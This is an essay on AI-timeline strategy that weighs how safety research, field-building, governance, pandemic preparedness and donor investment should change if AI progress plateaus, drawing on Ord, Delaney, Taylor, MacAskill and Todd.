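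Other work is more valuable when it starts early. A field heading in the wrong direction benefits more the sooner it changes course. Skills and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Money and movements can grow, and Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to wait for earlier steps to be finished, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people should first build up general resources such as money, influence and supporters, and do most of the specific research later. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real or makes the subject respectable.

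When Ord wrote this in 2014, the median expert in a survey of 174 expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. Developers have since built systems that researchers can study directly, and many forecasts now put human-level AI within a decade, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait. A plateau would put human-level AI decades away again, and much of Ord's advice would apply as it did then.

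Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives a simple way to discount slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving before then. This risk reduces the book's expected value to 80 percent of what it would otherwise be. The book is still worth writing if, ignoring that risk, it would do more than 1.25 times (1 / 0.8) as much good as the best immediate alternative.

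With a distribution as broad as Ord's, the discount grows slowly as projects get longer. Under the same log-normal extension as before, a twenty-year project keeps about 38 percent of its value, so it has to be 2.6 times as good as the alternative. Someone who sees a 70 percent chance of transformative AI within five years should apply a much larger discount, because even a five-year project keeps only 30 percent of its value and has to be 3.3 times as good.

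Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. His examples include founding a research field or an organisation, completing a PhD and rising through a government department. He thinks people who work on transformative AI probably underrate such projects.

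### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Ord's 80 percent is only the chance of finishing in time. He accepts that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. If transformative AI arrives in three years, the few people already working on the problem will have to do most of the work, whereas if it takes thirty, governments and companies will have had time to join in.

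Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that people can plan better for a near future, since they know roughly which companies, methods and politicians will matter. Anyone who thinks the overall danger is fairly low should expect most of it to come from advanced AI arriving unusually early, when the world is least prepared. Switching from urgent work to slow work is also easier than the reverse, because a longer timeline leaves time to make a new plan.

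Delaney also lists reasons to favour longer timelines. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years. People who think humanity will almost certainly fail if AI comes soon should focus on worlds where it comes late, because their work could make a difference only in those worlds. Delaney finds the case for urgency a little stronger and suggests acting as if AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. In Ord's distribution, the 30th percentile is about seven years away and the median is twelve.

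If the scores in the invented example ignored how few people are prepared for early arrival, the figures in the early column should be higher. With the second set of probabilities, raising those figures by just 17 percent puts alignment research level with institution-building again, and any larger increase puts it ahead.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future goes well. They each estimated the chance of that for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. In Taylor's figures below, each row assumes that humanity has avoided an AI takeover and the failures in the rows above.

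| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by a handful of people | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding later failures of judgement or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

(The note gives 14 percent for 2045, but its inputs multiply to 16.) By these figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth about 1.3 times as much as preventing one in 2027. MacAskill's inputs give 1.5. Someone should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50 percent more in that year than in 2035.

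Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that test. They advise donors to plan for dates closer to 2035, because the field could not spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They tentatively recommend planning for 2045 for people who work on problems other than AI takeover, such as coups.

They call all this rough and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The drop after 2035 comes mainly from their view that China would have more influence by then and that this would make the future worse. A reader who disagrees about China has reason to put more weight on late arrival, including arrival after a plateau.

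### Alignment research and the people who do it

Much alignment research tests methods on current models. This is the most useful kind if transformative AI arrives early, because the first transformative systems will probably resemble today's. In a plateau, its value depends on why AI stalled. If governments banned further progress or investors stopped funding it, developers could later resume with similar methods, and the research would still apply. If existing methods had reached their limits, progress would probably resume with new ones, and less of the research might apply. In the estimates behind the 2.6 percent figure, bans and lost funding account for four-fifths of the chance of a stall, so at least part of this work would probably remain useful after a plateau.

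A new method could also be more dangerous. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that current models may be unusually easy to make safe because they learn a great deal about human values from human text. A system that learned from scratch by playing strategy games would lack that background. Foundational alignment theory looks for principles that hold for any capable system, so it would still be useful after such a change. It requires many results that build on one another, and a plateau would give researchers time to produce them.

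But preparing for a plateau doesn't require doing most of this theory now. If AI froze at its 2026 level, researchers could still use its mathematical ability to develop alignment theory during the stall, probably at much lower cost than today. Ord's nearsightedness argument applies here too, since better tools make early work look wasteful. The best reason to do theory now is that it might help in the early or middle world.

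Field-building (recruiting and training people) gains more from an early start because it compounds. Taylor and MacAskill say that effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Twenty years at those rates would make it between 7 and 87 times as large. The upper figure is hard to believe, because a movement runs out of people who are easy to persuade. Even so, reaching school and university students makes far more sense if AI arrives in 2045 than in 2027, as does supporting candidates for junior political office, who need time to reach senior posts.

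A plateau would also threaten growth more than any other part of the argument. Taylor and MacAskill warn that a movement can fizzle out, drift from its original values or lose its resources. If AI stopped improving, fewer students would choose to study its dangers, and some researchers would leave for fields with better prospects. A field that shrank by 5 percent a year would have 36 percent of its people left after twenty years. Field-builders preparing for a plateau should therefore consider whether people would stay, as well as how many join. Even a small group that stays can matter a great deal, as neural-network researchers did in the second AI winter.

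### Governing AI that has stopped improving

AI frozen at its 2026 level would still need rules, because more and more people would be able to use its hacking skills. If AI chips kept improving at their present rate, running the same model would cost about one-fiftieth as much after ten years (1 / 1.49^10).

Taylor and MacAskill expect a decade of wider AI use to bring dangers and defences. More people could get help with making biological weapons, but AI could also strengthen protection against disease. Propaganda could become more convincing, but AI tools could also help people reason and governments make decisions. Taylor and MacAskill lean weakly towards thinking that wider use would leave the world better prepared for more advanced AI.

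A stall would make good rules easier to write. If a law takes three years to pass and changes in AI make it obsolete two years after it is drafted, it is out of date before it takes effect. If AI barely changed for twenty years, the same law could work for seventeen, and regulators could correct it as they learned from accidents and court cases. Rules about how people use AI would benefit most. Rules that apply only to new models more powerful than any before would rarely apply until progress resumed, and governments might let the agencies that enforce them weaken.

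International agreements need even more time than domestic laws. Delaney cites some of them as work that may succeed only over long periods, because many steps have to happen in sequence. Governments have to build trust, agree on what inspectors may see, and test the inspections before relying on them. Countries might also accept limits more readily if nobody expected to win an AI race soon.

Changes in power during a long wait could undo some of these advantages. Ord thinks that by 2035 American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, and that China may have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its advanced chips. Taylor and MacAskill consider China and the United States about equally likely to lead AI by 2045. An agreement that depended on today's few chip suppliers could therefore fail during a plateau. Helping to develop AI safety research in China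 would be more useful, and people can't do that at the last moment.

A plateau also reduces the harm of having the wrong government in power today. Delaney notes that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI have a reason to plan for longer timelines. Ord similarly advises people not to compromise their values too much to please whoever now runs companies and governments.

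### Science, population, pandemics and war

Policies that raise the number of researchers could shorten a plateau or prevent one. MacAskill's fear of a long stagnation is the main argument for treating them as protection against catastrophe. Suppose such policies ended every plateau ten years sooner, and the annual risk of catastrophe was 0.1 percent. They would prevent about 1 percentage point of risk per plateau, or 0.026 points after multiplying by the 2.6 percent chance of a plateau. Cutting the risk of AI takeover, which MacAskill put at 3 percent in 2022, by one-hundredth would prevent about as much. That is a small benefit for something as difficult as ending every plateau a decade early. If the chance of a plateau were 35 percent, the same policies would prevent 0.35 points of risk and would look much more worthwhile.

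Raising birth rates would be an especially slow way to add researchers. A child born in 2027 will be 25 in 2052. On Ord's distribution, there is about a one in three chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, so the expected research benefit of more births falls by about two-thirds, before any other discounts. Educating and employing talented people who are already alive would add researchers sooner. Both policies may be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to AI, such as helping people have the families they want or escape poverty.

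Protection against pandemics and war is useful in all three worlds, but a plateau makes it more valuable because people are exposed to these risks for longer. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, halving it lowers the total risk by about 0.25 percentage points over five years and about 2.4 points over fifty.

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates give some support for a risk of about that size. If superhuman AI arrives in 2045 rather than 2027, the chance of avoiding catastrophes other than takeover is 2 percentage points lower in Taylor's estimates and 3 points lower in MacAskill's, or 0.11 to 0.17 points for each year of delay. They suspect that the years before superhuman AI are unusually dangerous, because early AI could help people engineer diseases and rivalry over AI could lead to war. A plateau would prolong the danger from engineered diseases but might reduce the risk of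 war, if countries no longer feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

### Saving money to give later

Donors who save can wait to see whether AI progress stalls before they spend. Ord suggested in 2014 that invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. The gain depends on investments growing faster than wages. If investments return 5 percent a year and wages rise by 2 percent, savings buy 1.8 times as much labour after twenty years. In a stagnant economy with returns of 2 percent and wage growth of 0.8 percent, they buy only 1.3 times as much. These rates are illustrative, but slow growth would probably reduce returns.

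Donors who save for a plateau also risk transformative AI arriving first and making their money useless. With the higher returns, money saved for five years buys 16 percent more labour. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives first, the expected value of saving is 0.93 times that of spending today (1.16 × 0.8). Saving is then worthwhile only if donors expect to find better projects later. One reason they might, according to Taylor and MacAskill, is that AI workers could be much easier to hire in large numbers than people. In a plateau, though, those workers would still lack whatever skills the models of 2026 lack.

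### Donors whose wealth is in AI shares

Much of the money that could pay for this work is held in AI company shares, which would lose value in the same events that might start a stall. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, a gift that *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a charitable fund. The foundation that controls OpenAI holds a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

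These total $317 billion. If AI shares fell as far as the Nasdaq did after 2000, about $63 billion would remain. Giving could fall further. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports from the company's filing that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

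Most of this money may never go to AI safety, because Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving. But even after such a crash, one percent of the remaining $63 billion would be more than six times the $100 million the world reportedly spent in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. The immediate danger is to organisations that expand assuming share prices will hold.

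Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, warned of this well before the listing. Other investments would probably fall at the same time, so even donors who also owned other shares could lose half their capital. Todd partly defends holding AI shares as *mission hedging*, which means choosing investments that pay most when the problem is most urgent. The shares rise if AI advances quickly, which gives donors more to spend, and although a stall would leave them with less, the danger would also be less immediate.

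Selling all AI shares could be expensive. Todd estimates that donors who owned none would miss at least 95 percent of their potential returns if AI became transformative. Greg Colbourn replied that owning the shares creates a conflict of interest, because people who expect to give away a fortune made from AI may hesitate to support a pause in its development. Todd shares that worry but doesn't think it outweighs the possible gains.

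Mission hedging leaves donors with the least money in a plateau, when slow work would have the most time to succeed. Another commenter suggested that people who are pessimistic about alignment should want the opposite, a portfolio that gains when AI shares crash, because they could then use the extra years. A mixed portfolio provides much of that benefit at little cost. For example, a donor with $100 million in AI shares who moves a tenth of it into safe bonds gives up at most a tenth of the gains in a boom. After an 80 percent crash, the donor has $28 million (0.2 × 90 + 10) instead of $20 million, which is 40 percent more.

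### Lost credibility and extra time

If AI stopped improving, people who had warned about it would look foolish for a while. Todd thinks the public might see them as alarmists who fell for a bubble, and new AI laws would be harder to pass for some years. Funding cuts and hostile coverage could then damage morale and lead to further losses.

Something like this happened briefly in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out and disappointed many people. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He mainly argued that several companies were competing closely, so no single model was about to dominate, though he allowed that this could change. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's existing trend and raised the concern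 that officials would gain a false sense of security.

The mood had reversed a year later. After a warning about AI catastrophe spread widely in September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). AI had improved greatly in the meantime. In a plateau, no such improvement would prove the sceptics wrong, so lost credibility could take decades to recover.

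Forecasters could limit the damage by giving a range and the chance of a much later date, which is more accurate than naming a single year and easier to defend afterwards. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the date after which they may complain that nothing has happened. He expected some of these complaints in 2027 because so many people had heard of AI 2027, a scenario that its authors meant as an illustration. Todd similarly advises against hyping short-term capabilities, because that makes the case for safety seem to depend on them.

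*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that people will ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, and argues that lasting reform needs agreement among civic groups that often oppose each other. These groups could unite around harms from existing AI systems, which a stall would not remove. A campaign based only on superintelligence would give them much less reason to join.

The extra time could still be worth more than the lost support. Wiblin thinks that two years is nowhere near enough to prepare for AI that can do all human intellectual work, and that even ten years isn't comfortable. Suppose transformative AI would have arrived in five years, but a plateau delays it by twenty years. If half the safety field left when the stall began, the rest would do as much work in those twenty years as the full field could do in ten. They would do less than the full field could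 do in five years only if more than three-quarters of the field left. An 80 percent cut in funding could cause that many people to leave if organisations had no reserves.
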